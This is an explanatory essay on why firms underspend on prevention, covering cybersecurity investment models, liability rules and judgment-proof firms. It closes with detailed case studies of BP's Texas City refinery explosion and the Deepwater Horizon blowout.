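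Other people's neglect doesn't always discourage prevention. Kunreuther and Heal point out that people have more reason to get vaccinated when few others have. The effect of neglect depends on whether a firm's precautions still work when its neighbours take none. Where they do not, investment by a few firms may lead others to invest. Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* (2003), which allows firms to differ from one another, gives conditions under which this happens.

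### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

One remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they cause others. In the two-airline example, an airline that was liable for bombs it passed to the other would pay up to $300,000 for screening. Kunreuther and Heal doubt that courts could apply such a rule cheaply. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and London, and investigators took months to trace it.

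Even when the cause of the harm is clear, a firm cannot pay more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A firm with $10m in assets loses $10m whether a court awards its victims $10m or $100m, so it has no financial reason to guard against the part of the harm above $10m.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose that a breach does $100m of harm, all of it to outsiders, and that the law makes the firm liable for all of it. A firm with ample assets would spend $4.98m on security. A firm with only $10m would spend about $1.23m, the same as if the breach did only $10m of harm. This ignores a small incentive to spend more, since money already spent on security cannot be lost in a breach. A legal cap on damages, such as the one in US oil-spill law, has a similar effect even on a rich firm, provided the cap holds.

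How much a firm spends depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, where the firm pays whether or not it was careless, only a firm with at least $100m would spend the full $4.98m. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays nothing if it has met the required standard of care. If the court sets that standard at $4.98m of spending, a firm with $10m would ignore it, because spending $1.23m and risking bankruptcy has an expected cost of $2.96m, which is less than the cost of meeting the standard. But a firm with more than $25m would find it cheaper to meet the standard. A negligence rule can therefore get much smaller firms to spend the full amount, provided that the court knows what the right amount was.

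Compulsory liability insurance could also help, because an insurer able to pay for the whole loss would take all of it into account. But the insurer would have to see what precautions the firm takes. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) note in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* that insurers can observe prevention only partly, so they may set minimum protections and enforce them with audits and penalties.

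### Clustered attacks and attackers who respond

Callegaro and colleagues focus mainly on timing. The original model covers a single period, but attacks tend to arrive in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. In their version, each attack temporarily raises the rate at which further attacks arrive. The firm can adjust its spending continuously, and its defences lose value as technology changes.

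They assume about 60 attacks in a year and an average loss of $10,000 per breach, far below the nearly $5m that IBM reported as the average in 2024. The best policy raises spending during a burst of attacks and lets it fall afterwards. Its net benefit is up to 15% greater than that of the best constant rate of spending when the firm starts with weak defences, but only 2.6% greater when its defences are already strong.

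Most of that gain comes from using the right average number of attacks rather than from tracking the bursts, because the firm in the model is indifferent to risk. Callegaro and colleagues tested a policy that used the right average but ignored clustering. The fully adaptive policy beat it by only 0.04% to 0.6% for a firm starting with no extra security. It beat a policy that assumed only the background rate of 27 attacks a year by 7.6% to 11.4%.

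They report that greater clustering of attacks calls for substantially more spending. But they increase clustering by making the effect of each attack fade more slowly, which by their formula also raises the expected number of attacks in the year from about 33 to 61. Much of the extra spending is probably a response to the additional attacks. Faster obsolescence, by contrast, lowers the best level of spending, because the firm gets less lasting protection for its money.

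The answer changes more when the attacker weighs costs and gains. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the firm chooses its defences first, and the attacker then decides how many attempts to make. In one of their examples, if we take the units to be millions of dollars, a breach costs the firm $10m and earns the attacker $10m, and each attempt costs the attacker $1m. Each attempt has a 75% chance of success if the firm spends nothing, and the first $1m of spending halves that chance.

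For a single attack, the Gordon-Loeb formula gives an optimal spend of $1.74m. If the attacker can respond, the firm's cheapest option is to spend about $6.88m. Each attempt then has a 9.5% chance of success, so the attacker would spend $1m to gain $0.95m on average, and gives up. The firm has spent 69% of the potential loss, well above the 37% ceiling, even though S meets the rule's condition. The ceiling doesn't hold because spending now also changes the number of attacks.

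Neither model includes losses to outsiders, so both describe what is best for the firm alone. Deterrence may even reverse the externality. If an attacker who gives up on one firm moves to another, the first firm's defences harm the second, and firms could spend too much.

### Why better information for investors would not help

In the worked example with $10m of outside losses, the firm stops spending when the last dollar averts one dollar of its own loss and one dollar of other people's. It therefore rejects further security that averts less than $2 of total loss per $1 spent. The manager in the simplified version of Stein's model applied the same $2 threshold, but there the firm bore the whole loss.

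Full disclosure to investors would lower the hurdle to $1 for Stein's manager but would not change it for the firm with the externality. Unless they also owned shares in the firms that a breach would harm, shareholders who could see the full security budget would approve of $1.23m, because raising it to $1.95m would cost them $210,000. If conscientious managers had been spending $1.95m, disclosure might lead investors to demand a cut.

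Information about a firm's security can help if it reaches people who bear the loss and can take their business elsewhere. In December 2025, Japan's economy ministry announced a scheme that would publish security grades from three to five stars. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension*, modelled how suppliers would respond if customers used the grades to choose between them. As the scheme spreads in the simulations, firms without a grade lose business and so have a reason to join. But generous subsidies for the lowest grade can leave firms content to stay there. That grade requires a firm's own declaration, confirmed by security experts, while the four-star grade requires certification by an outside body. The scheme is still in preparation, so the results show a risk in its design rather than how firms have behaved.

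Greater liability should raise spending under either account, as long as the firm can pay, so a rise in spending after a change in the law would not distinguish between them. Disclosure to investors is a better test, because it should raise spending only where managers had been hiding cuts. But customers and regulators usually see the same disclosures, and their reactions might also lead a firm to spend more.

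## The Texas City refinery explosion of 2005

In the models, managers may spend too little on prevention with or without realising it. Investigators of the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery could check what managers knew, because they obtained emails, audits and budget papers from the years before it. Most of this evidence appears in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

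### The accident

On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators restarted a distillation tower in the isomerisation unit, which makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped in flammable liquid while the valve that should have let it out stayed shut. The liquid was normally six and a half feet deep. By 1 pm it had reached 158 feet in a tower 170 feet tall, but the level gauge showed less than nine feet and falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) reported that the gauge had been wrongly calibrated from data sheets not updated since about 1975.

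The liquid spilled over into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened three relief valves, which emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel that receives emergency discharges. The drum had a 1950s design, was too small for the flow, and vented straight into the air through a 113-foot stack. In a safer system, a vessel catches the liquid and a flare burns off the vapour. About 7,600 gallons of liquid shot out of the stack in under two minutes and formed a vapour cloud, which probably ignited when a diesel pickup idling nearby backfired.

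The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum. BP had put the trailers there mainly because the location was convenient for maintenance work on a different unit. Nobody moved the contractors away before the start-up, although start-ups are among the most dangerous times in a refinery.

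### Budgets from 1992 to 2005

The oil company Amoco owned the refinery until merging with BP at the end of 1998. In October 2002, BP staff investigated why the site was in such poor condition. They found that between 1992 and 1999 its fixed costs, which include pay, training and routine maintenance, had fallen by 52%, and its total maintenance spending by 41%. Capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000. They concluded that the refinery's problems with worn and unreliable equipment were "clearly linked" to the reduction in maintenance spending.

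BP had added to Amoco's cuts. In 1999 its chief executive set a target of reducing cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001. Texas City achieved a 23% cut in the first year. It cut $33m, or 45%, from capital spending on safety and legal compliance, and reduced inspection staff, fire drills and training courses. The head of another BP refinery thought the target was unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full, so managers evidently had some room to resist.

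Some of these cuts affected the control room. The refinery reduced the number of control-board operators covering the isomerisation area from two to one, and later gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. Its central training staff shrank from 28 in 1998 to eight in 2004, while the training budget halved to $1.4m. On the day of the explosion, one operator was handling the start-up and two other units, on the 29th consecutive day of 12-hour shifts.

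BP's managers received increasingly specific warnings. In 2002 a new site director found the refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001, and reported serious concerns about a possible major accident. It recommended spending another $235m on maintenance, mostly for infrastructure such as storage tanks, docks and utilities. It also proposed a further study of what the process units needed, but nobody carried it out. The five-year, $150m programme that managers drew up in response also left out the process units. Some of the money BP set aside for prevention therefore went to parts of the refinery that had little to do with the accident.

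BP's head of refining told refinery managers in October 2002 that the business was in "crisis mode" financially. A 2003 maintenance assessment found that the part of the refinery containing the isomerisation unit scored below the acceptable minimum on 22 of 24 elements. Staff there reported that when managers made cuts, they usually cut reliability improvements. An audit in September 2003 described a "checkbook mentality", in which units spent whatever money they had and left known risks unaddressed when it ran out.

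In 2004 a furnace pipe ruptured and caused a $30m fire, and two other accidents killed three workers. Later that year, BP's refining leadership issued a "challenge" to cut the 2005 budget by 25%. Initial plans applied the cut to capital spending, including spending on safety. The head of Texas City argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of the money restored.

The refinery made more than $1bn in 2004, its best profit ever and more than any other BP refinery, so it was not short of cash. The 2005 cut had been in force for less than three months before the explosion, so it is very unlikely to have worn out the equipment. It matters more as evidence of what BP's executives were prepared to cut after three deaths and several years of warnings.

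### The decision not to replace the drum

A flare would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The refinery's owners had several opportunities to install one.

| Date | Opportunity | Amount on record | Why nothing came of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991–92 | Amoco's planners propose eliminating stacks that vent to the air | None | Regulators seemed unlikely to require it |
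| 1992–94 | OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, cites a similar drum and lists a flare as a remedy | None | Amoco contests the citation and OSHA withdraws it |
| 1993 | New sewers for every process unit, with flares replacing all the stacks | $400m | Cost |
| 1997 | Amoco replaces the isomerisation unit's ageing drum and stack | None | Amoco installs similar equipment |
| Early 2002 | Engineers offer to size a new flare line for the isomerisation unit as well | $150,000 saved by using a smaller pipe | Financial pressure and uncertainty about future rules |
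| 2002–03 | The Clean Streams project, intended to reduce or end the use of blowdown drums | $6m, rising to $89m | Managers narrow the project to meeting a limit on benzene waste |

The 1997 replacement is the hardest to defend, because Amoco was already paying for a new drum and stack, and its own safety standard required a flare or closed system whenever it made a major modification. BP managers later told investigators that the work did not count because it was a like-for-like replacement, but the standard had no exemption for such replacements.

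The $150,000 was the saving from using a smaller pipe, not the full price of connecting the drum to the flare line, which would also have needed a vessel large enough to hold the liquid. Contractors designing the line for a neighbouring unit had asked whether it should also serve the isomerisation unit, since they could use a smaller pipe if it didn't. A refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".

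Clean Streams began as a way to comply with environmental rules. Its engineers considered turning the drum into part of a flare system but rejected the idea because they lacked an up-to-date study of the relief valves and connected pipes. Federal rules required that study, and budget cuts had postponed it until the end of 2004. The team instead planned to divert liquids containing benzene and leave the relief valves discharging to the drum in emergencies. The release in March 2005 came through those valves, so the version of the project that BP cancelled in 2003 would probably not have prevented the explosion.

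The refusals should be judged by what the owners could have known at the time, even though they appear to have saved very little compared with the losses of more than $1.5bn and BP's $21m fine. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives no price for connecting this drum alone to a flare. Suppose, as a deliberately high guess, that it would have cost the whole $89m. Spread over 20 years at a discount rate of 10%, that is about $10.5m a year. If BP bore the full $1.5bn loss, the flare would have paid for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.7 percentage points.

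By April 2003, when managers narrowed the project, the drum and its stack had been involved in seven serious releases or fires in a little over nine years. In one of them, in February 1994, another tower in the same unit had overfilled and sent a vapour cloud out through the stack. If only one in a hundred such incidents would otherwise have become a disaster on the scale of 2005, a flare was worth buying even at the inflated price. An eighth incident followed in 2004. (The summary of the final report states that the owners investigated none of the eight, but its main text counts two that they investigated as safety incidents.)

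This calculation does not require knowing in advance which drum would fail, because the same reasoning would apply to any other blowdown system with a similar record. After the explosion, BP found that 17 of the 22 blowdown systems at its US refineries handled flammable material, and it pledged to eliminate them all. The reasoning is harder to apply to the $400m project, because Amoco turned it down in 1993, before the first of the eight incidents, and most of the money may have been for sewers.

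### What the injury rate hid

BP's main safety measure was the injury rate, which was improving at Texas City and was about a third of the industry average before the explosion. In July 2004, four months after the furnace fire, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" rate to the chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business. Costs made up 50% of the refinery's bonus formula and safety 10%, and in 2003–04 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the formula.

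Process safety was deteriorating over the same period. The panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, found that incidents in which material escaped from equipment at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2002, staff completed 95% of the process-safety tasks that audits and accident investigations had called for, but by 2004 this had fallen to 79%, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager said that completion had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Budgets and other things also changed during those years, so these figures don't isolate the effect of bonuses.

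According to BP's head of refining safety, the company's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The refinery had meanwhile expanded a programme in which employees watched one another work and commented on unsafe behaviour, and they reported 48,000 observations in 2004. The programme seldom examined process safety, so employees were much more likely to comment on a worker without gloves than on a drum without a flare.

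Baker and colleagues found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries. They also thought BP's structure had left its process-safety specialists with little influence. Amoco had a central process-safety group that reported to a senior vice-president. After the two companies merged, BP dismantled the group and left most decisions to individual sites.

BP had good reason to distrust the injury rate by then. Its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents in 2000. In 2004, three BP engineers, including Texas City's process safety manager, published an article on the lessons. They warned that measures such as days off work were not a good indicator of process safety.

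OSHA also relied on injury rates, directing its inspections mainly at workplaces where they were high. Before the explosion, it had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. Ten people had died in accidents at the site over the previous 20 years, and OSHA had collected $77,860 in fines there in that time. The refinery's low injury rate therefore helped keep away inspectors who might have required the missing relief-valve study.

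### BP's reply on budgets

BP denied that its budgets were a root cause of the explosion. *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (*Oil & Gas Journal*, 2006) describes the company's own inquiry. BP's investigators identified four critical factors without which the accident would not have happened, then looked for the causes behind them. Investigators who start from necessary conditions will naturally concentrate on equipment and procedures, because it is much harder to show that the tower would not have overfilled if the maintenance budget had been larger by a particular amount.

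Some evidence supports BP's side. Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, and its maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–04. Several of the failures that led to the explosion would also have cost little to correct. Supervisors knew that the level gauge was faulty and signed off the equipment checks anyway. BP had no rule about what one shift must tell the next, and moving the trailers would mostly have meant a longer walk for the contractors.

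But a firm can spend heavily on maintenance and still do too little prevention, as the capability trap shows. Much of the increase in 2003–04 paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is fit to run. Texas City spent more on maintenance than its competitors, and in 2004 BP's managers adopted a goal of closing the gap by cutting spending by 25%. But the gap could have been a sign that earlier neglect had made the refinery expensive to keep running.

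Specific cuts were also linked to the accident. Budget cuts delayed the study, and a flare was ruled out because the study had not been done. Cost-cutting also removed the second control-board operator, although BP's own reviewers had twice recommended having one present for start-ups. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore included budget cuts among the root causes, along with poor oversight and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. BP's denial is reasonable if it means only that no single cut caused the explosion, but if it means that budgets made no important difference, it conflicts with the company's own internal studies.

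### What changed afterwards

The CSB reports in its March 2025 digest that 25 of the 26 recommendations from its investigation had been closed successfully. In addition to the process-safety indicators described earlier, the American Petroleum Institute wrote one standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas and another that limits working hours and consecutive days of work. In 2014 it also revised its guidance on relief systems to require safer alternatives, such as flares, where venting to the air could create an explosive vapour cloud.

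The new rules on trailers may already have helped. The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, moved contractor trailers off the site in the early 2000s and from 2013 required blast-resistant ones during major maintenance. When the refinery exploded in 2018, an operator was inside a thick-walled control room. He or she later told investigators that the workers immediately thought the money had been well spent. People could see the benefit of prevention in this unusual case because the accident happened with the protection in place.

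BP appointed directors to oversee process safety and began tracking indicators such as fires, leaks and overdue inspections. The CSB formally accepted these responses between 2013 and 2016, after BP had also suffered the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The agency was judging whether BP had acted on its recommendations, so its acceptance doesn't establish that accidents became less frequent.

The recommendation that deals most directly with money remains open. Federal OSHA rules require companies to review the safety consequences of changing a chemical, a procedure or a piece of equipment, but not of cutting a budget, reducing staff or merging with another company. In 2007, investigators asked OSHA to extend the requirement to these organizational changes. As of March 2025, OSHA's response was still officially rated "unacceptable".

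A mandatory review of the 1999 cuts might not have saved the contractors, since BP already required reviews of staffing changes at Texas City but failed to act on their recommendations about start-ups. It would still have forced someone to write down which inspections and training courses the refinery could do without, and given OSHA something to check. The CSB thinks assessing these changes would have made the explosion less likely.

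### Which explanation fits

Documented warnings strongly suggest that BP knew the refinery was dangerous. In November 2004 its managers showed supervisors a slide stating that Texas City was not a safe place to work. The refinery's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, listed a death at the site within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. London executives had seen the 2002 study, and in February 2005 two senior refining executives heard about the plant's poor condition and the effects of budget cuts.

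A narrower version of *misjudged risk* is still plausible. Executives could have known that major accidents were possible but put the odds much too low, especially with the injury rate improving. Formal hazard reviews of the isomerisation unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003 all missed the danger of overfilling the tower. The warning that the site might kill someone could equally have referred to a fall, and most of what executives heard was about the general state of the refinery. But nobody needed to foresee the exact sequence of events to see the case for repairing alarms and training operators.

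There is also unusually direct evidence for *unseen benefit*. In early 2005, consultants studying the refinery's safety culture reported that managers were judged on injuries during their own tenure. Saving money on the condition of equipment was more acceptable, they found, because the consequences might come on "someone else's watch". This was a realistic expectation, since the refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, according to Baker and colleagues. But the explanation fits local managers better than the executives above them. In signal-jamming, the people judging the manager can't see the cuts, whereas BP's executives set the cuts themselves, and the head of the refinery told them that the latest one was too deep.

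The drum's history partly supports *loss borne by others*. The owners repeatedly based their decisions on what regulators required. Amoco declined to fund flares when it expected no new rule, and BP reduced Clean Streams to what the benzene limit demanded. The people who died worked for contractors, and the fines before 2005 were trivial. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the size of BP's own potential loss. Even if BP had expected to bear only half of the $1.5bn, a flare costing the full $89m would have been worth buying if about one in fifty of the drum's incidents would have led to such an accident. Managers who understood the odds would have had a strong selfish reason to install one, unless they thought the true proportion was much lower.

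*Adequate spending* is the least convincing of the four. The relief-valve study was 13 years overdue under federal law, and the drum did not meet the company's own standard. The total maintenance budget may have been large enough for a refinery in good condition, but too much of it went to repairing equipment that had already broken.

BP most likely underspent on prevention because the benefits were unseen and it misjudged the risk. Managers earned credit for lower costs and fewer injuries, and their superiors came to believe the danger was under control partly because the injury rate was falling. Weak enforcement made it easier for BP to keep underspending, but spending more would probably have served its shareholders better.

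## The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig above it, the Deepwater Horizon. The explosions killed 11 people and injured at least 17. The rig sank two days later, and oil ran into the sea for 87 days, at a rate that MIT Sloan (2024) equates to an Exxon Valdez spill every four to five days. Five years earlier, BP had a less severe disaster at Texas City, where its executives had cut budgets for years. At Macondo, the company was spending far more than planned, and engineers and drillers gave up safeguards in a series of small decisions.

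The Macondo well lay in 5,000 feet of water, about 50 miles off Louisiana. BP's engineers in Houston designed the well, and two BP supervisors on the rig directed the work. Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig and employed its crew. Halliburton, an oil-services company, supplied and pumped the cement.

According to the *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, BP's drilling was $60m over budget and 54 days behind schedule by 9 April, and each further day with the rig cost it about $1m. Two other wells were waiting for the rig, and BP had to start drilling one of them by 16 May or face losing the lease.

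Drillers hold back oil and gas by filling a well with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, gas flows in, and if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. At BP's Macondo well, almost no safe range of mud weights was left, so the company stopped drilling early and prepared to leave the well for a cheaper rig to finish later. The crew first had to line the bottom of the well with steel casing, cement it in place, and replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, which would leave the well dependent on the cement to hold back the oil and gas.

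### Nine decisions that raised the risk

A month after the explosion, President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of its report, lists nine decisions that increased the risk. The Commission thought a safer alternative to each was available.

| Decision | Who made it | Did it save time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
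| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred design | BP on shore | Yes |
| Not waiting for cement test results, or not redesigning the cement | Halliburton, perhaps with BP, on shore | Yes |
| Not running a cement evaluation log | BP on shore | Yes |
| Using leftover materials as the fluid separating mud from seawater | BP on shore | Yes |
| Removing mud from the pipe up to the rig before setting a second cement plug | BP on shore | Unclear |
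| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | BP on shore, with the regulator's approval | Unclear |
| Installing no additional physical barriers | BP on shore | Yes |
| Not investigating troubling pressure-test results further | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig | Yes |
| Bypassing the mud tanks and doing other jobs while replacing the mud | Transocean, perhaps with BP, on the rig | Yes |

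*Centralizers* are devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP's design had called for at least 16, but its supplier had only six of the preferred type. On 15 April a Halliburton engineer's simulation predicted that with only six, the cement would leave channels of mud, through which gas could escape. BP flew 15 more to the rig. John Guide, who led BP's well team, then objected that they would take ten hours to install (a little over $400,000 of rig time). He also feared that loose parts would jam the casing on its way down.

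So Guide was weighing one physical danger against another, as well as saving time. A colleague agreed, writing in an email that he would rather repair bad cement later than get the casing stuck. BP's investigators later concluded that the team had wrongly believed the 15 centralizers were an inferior type. More centralizers would have made good cement more likely, though they would not have provided any information. The Commission suggests that BP might have obtained the type it wanted if it had checked before 15 April how many it needed.

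The plan to repair bad cement depended on detecting it. A *cement evaluation log* does this by using sound to find where cement has settled behind the casing. A team from the contractor Schlumberger was already on the rig to run the log, but BP sent the team home on the morning of 20 April because as much fluid had come out of the well during cementing as the crew had pumped in. This showed that the cement had not leaked into the rock, but it did not show that the cement was in the right place.

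One BP manager estimated that the log would take 10 to 12 hours and cost $128,000 to run, plus about $400,000 for the contractor's time. Adding the rig's daily cost brings the total to roughly $1m. The court found that the log would have shown that the top of the cement was in the wrong place, and that BP could then have repaired it. The Commission was more guarded, because the log cannot examine the cement at the very bottom of the casing and many companies run it only later. But given everything that had gone wrong, the Commission thought BP should have run the log or found equivalent evidence, and BP's own inquiry agreed.

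*Cement testing* might have revealed the problem earlier. Halliburton proposed cement foamed with nitrogen, which would be light enough not to crack the rock. If the foam is unstable, its bubbles merge and the hardened cement lets gas through. Two laboratory tests in February indicated that the foam was unstable. Halliburton sent BP one of the results in an attachment, without comment, and BP seems not to have examined it. A third test failed in April. For a fourth, Halliburton conditioned the sample for twice as long, then started the test at about 2 am on 18 April. Such tests normally take 48 hours, but Halliburton finished pumping the cement at 12:40 am on 20 April, about 80 minutes before the result was due.

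Waiting for that result would therefore have taken hours rather than days. It might not have helped, because the fourth test arguably showed a stable foam. The three failed tests were more useful evidence, but acting on them would have meant redesigning the cement, and the Commission does not estimate how long that would have taken. BP also had a financial reason to accept the recipe. The court found that the recipe reused cement left over from another well, which BP would otherwise have had to pay to discard and replace. The leftover cement contained an ingredient designed to break up foam.

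*The order of steps* is the hardest decision to explain as a way of saving money. BP planned to remove the mud between the seabed and the rig before setting a second cement plug, so for a time the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier in the well. Setting the plug first would have been safer because it would have put a second barrier in the way of the gas, though it would not have revealed the bad cement below. A plan that BP's engineers circulated on 14 April had the steps in this safer order. The Commission could not tell whether the order BP chose saved any time, and found no apparent reason for it.

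BP also wanted the plug unusually deep. Its engineers needed space to hang 3,000 feet of pipe in the well so that the pipe's weight would press a locking device into place. BP's own specialist in these devices had recommended heavier pipe and a plug only 1,300 feet down, which would have left more mud in the well. Federal rules normally allowed plugs no deeper than 1,000 feet, but an official approved BP's request in under 90 minutes.

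The crew did carry out the last safeguard, a negative-pressure test, in which they reduced the pressure in the well and checked that nothing flowed in. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it returned each time they released it, eventually reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. They repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow, and declared success at about 8 pm. Leftover materials that BP had used as a separating fluid may have blocked the second pipe. According to the Commission, the drill-pipe readings could only have meant a leak. Finding and repairing it might have taken many days.

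### Small decisions and their combined risk

The Commission wrote that many of the decisions, "whether purposeful or not", saved the companies significant time and money, but it could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. *Spill panel* (2010), an article in the regional news outlet *Facing South*, questioned a similar statement that commission members had made at a hearing, since the decisions so often saved time and money while adding risk. The pattern is suspicious, but a team that simply overlooked risks would also tend to save time, because safer procedures usually take longer.

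The Commission found no sign that BP's engineers had formally analysed the combined effect of the risks they were taking with the cement. The cement, the mud and the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed, could each have contained the well. Suppose each fails independently in one of every 100 wells, so all three fail together in one of every million. A shortcut that makes the cement ten times as likely to fail raises the chance of a blowout to one in 100,000. The blowout eventually cost BP about $65bn, so on these assumptions the shortcut adds $585,000 to its expected loss. The shortcut is therefore worth taking financially if it saves a day of work that costs $1m.

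If colleagues have already weakened the other two barriers in the same way, the same shortcut raises the chance of a blowout from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 and adds $58.5m to the expected loss. An engineer who assumes that the other barriers are sound will underestimate this added loss by a factor of 100. Three teams that each reasoned this way would save BP $3m in total and add about $65m to its expected loss.

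BP had a formal review process that might have caught this, but usually didn't apply it to changes in procedures during the last weeks of work on a well. Colleagues reviewed a well's initial design, and the formal process covered later changes to that design. The plan for leaving the well changed three times between 12 and 20 April, apparently without any formal review, and the rig crew first saw the final version on the day of the explosion.

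Information about the risk also failed to reach the people who needed it. In December 2009, gas had entered a well under another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after the well had passed a negative-pressure test and the crew had begun replacing mud with seawater. The crew closed the well in time, but Transocean lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5m. It prepared a presentation warning that barriers can fail even after passing a test. Forwarding this presentation and a later advisory to the Deepwater Horizon would have cost almost nothing, but by Transocean's own account neither reached the rig.

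The accounts for the Macondo well would have shown little evidence of budget cuts like those at Texas City. The well was over budget, and BP had spent five days in April repairing cracked rock. Prevention suffered because nobody had estimated the cost of the risk to weigh against the known cost of each hour of work.

### Overdue maintenance on the rig

Maintenance on the Deepwater Horizon had fallen behind. BP auditors who inspected the rig in September 2009 counted 390 overdue jobs, or 3,545 hours of work. Ten people working 12-hour shifts could have cleared them in about a month. A backlog of that size suggests the rig was poorly maintained, but it does not show that finishing any particular job would have prevented the blowout.

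If the blowout preventer lost contact with the rig, an automatic system should have closed a pair of blades to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Two control units could each trigger the blades. The court found that one had a flat battery and the other had a miswired valve. Transocean's policy was to change the batteries every year, but it had last changed this one in November 2007. A simple voltage test before the crew lowered the equipment to the seabed would have revealed the battery problem, and the manufacturer's standard test would have revealed the wiring error.

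In February 2010 the manufacturer warned Transocean that batteries in a spare unit had run down in less than a year. A supervisor on the rig tried to check the old battery but could not while the blowout preventer was on the well. There is no evidence that Transocean did anything more. Raising the preventer from a mile down takes days of rig time, so a test that would have been cheap weeks earlier had become expensive.

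The investigations reached different conclusions about how much the poor maintenance mattered. The court concluded that the blades would probably have sealed the well if Transocean had maintained the system properly. Transocean's expert argued that the blades did close that night, and some experts thought that the rush of oil and gas had already bent the pipe out of the blades' reach. The Commission reported before the forensic examination was complete and said only that poor maintenance may have been to blame. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also criticised the design, finding that nobody had designed or tested the system for the conditions it probably faced. If that is right, a new battery might not have been enough. In any case, the automatic system could not have prevented the explosions, because it was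 meant to act after the explosions had cut its connection to the rig.

Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. They toured the drilling cabin during the pressure test, and at least one noticed that the crew was having a small problem. The seven-year record covered personal safety, but nobody had tested the blowout preventer's automatic system for eight years, according to Transocean's senior supervisor for the equipment.

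### What the investigations concluded

BP published its own inquiry first, in September 2010. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deepwater Horizon* summarises it as eight key findings along a causal chain. Several barriers did fail, as BP found, but its account spreads the failures across several companies and explains less about why they happened together. The Commission traced most of them to management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. The National Academy of Engineering wrote of "a lack of safety-driven decision making" and added that dividing the work among many contractors made it harder for anyone to judge how much safety margin was left.

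In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier ruled that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct. He put 67% of the fault on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton (AFP, 2014). He went further than the Commission on motive, finding that the decision not to run the cement log was "primarily driven by a desire to save time and money" and that profit had motivated a dangerous decision to drill the last 100 feet.

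On several technical points, though, the judge was less critical of BP than others were. He accepted that its choice of casing was reasonable, and found that neither the shortage of centralizers nor the unstable foam had caused the blowout. In his view, most of the cement had left through a break in the casing and ended up in the wrong place. If so, two of the most criticised decisions at Macondo did not affect the outcome, although both were still reasons to run the log.

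The judge's finding that BP was reckless can be reconciled with the Commission's caution, because the definition he cited doesn't require anyone to have knowingly traded lives for money. Under that definition, people can be reckless if they know the facts but fail to appreciate a danger that a reasonable person would have seen. The court also had evidence that the Commission lacked. The judge heard weeks of evidence from opposing experts, while the Commission worked for six months without the power to compel testimony.

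### The liability cap and who paid

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an offshore well operator's liability for economic and environmental damage at $75m, which appeared to protect BP from most of the loss. The cap did not cover cleanup costs, and it did not apply if the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP gave up the cap in October 2010 under intense political pressure. It would almost certainly have lost that protection anyway, because the judge later found both gross negligence and a breach of the federal rules on cementing.

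BP estimated in 2018 that the disaster had cost it about $65bn before tax. This included roughly $14bn for the clean-up and a $20.8bn settlement with the federal government and five states. The settlement set the pollution penalty at $5.5bn, although JURIST's *Federal judge finds BP bears majority of responsibility for Deepwater Horizon disaster* (2014) had reported a possible figure of $18bn. The judge thought BP's conduct bad enough to justify punitive damages, but Courthouse News reports that an appeal court's precedent prevented him from awarding them.

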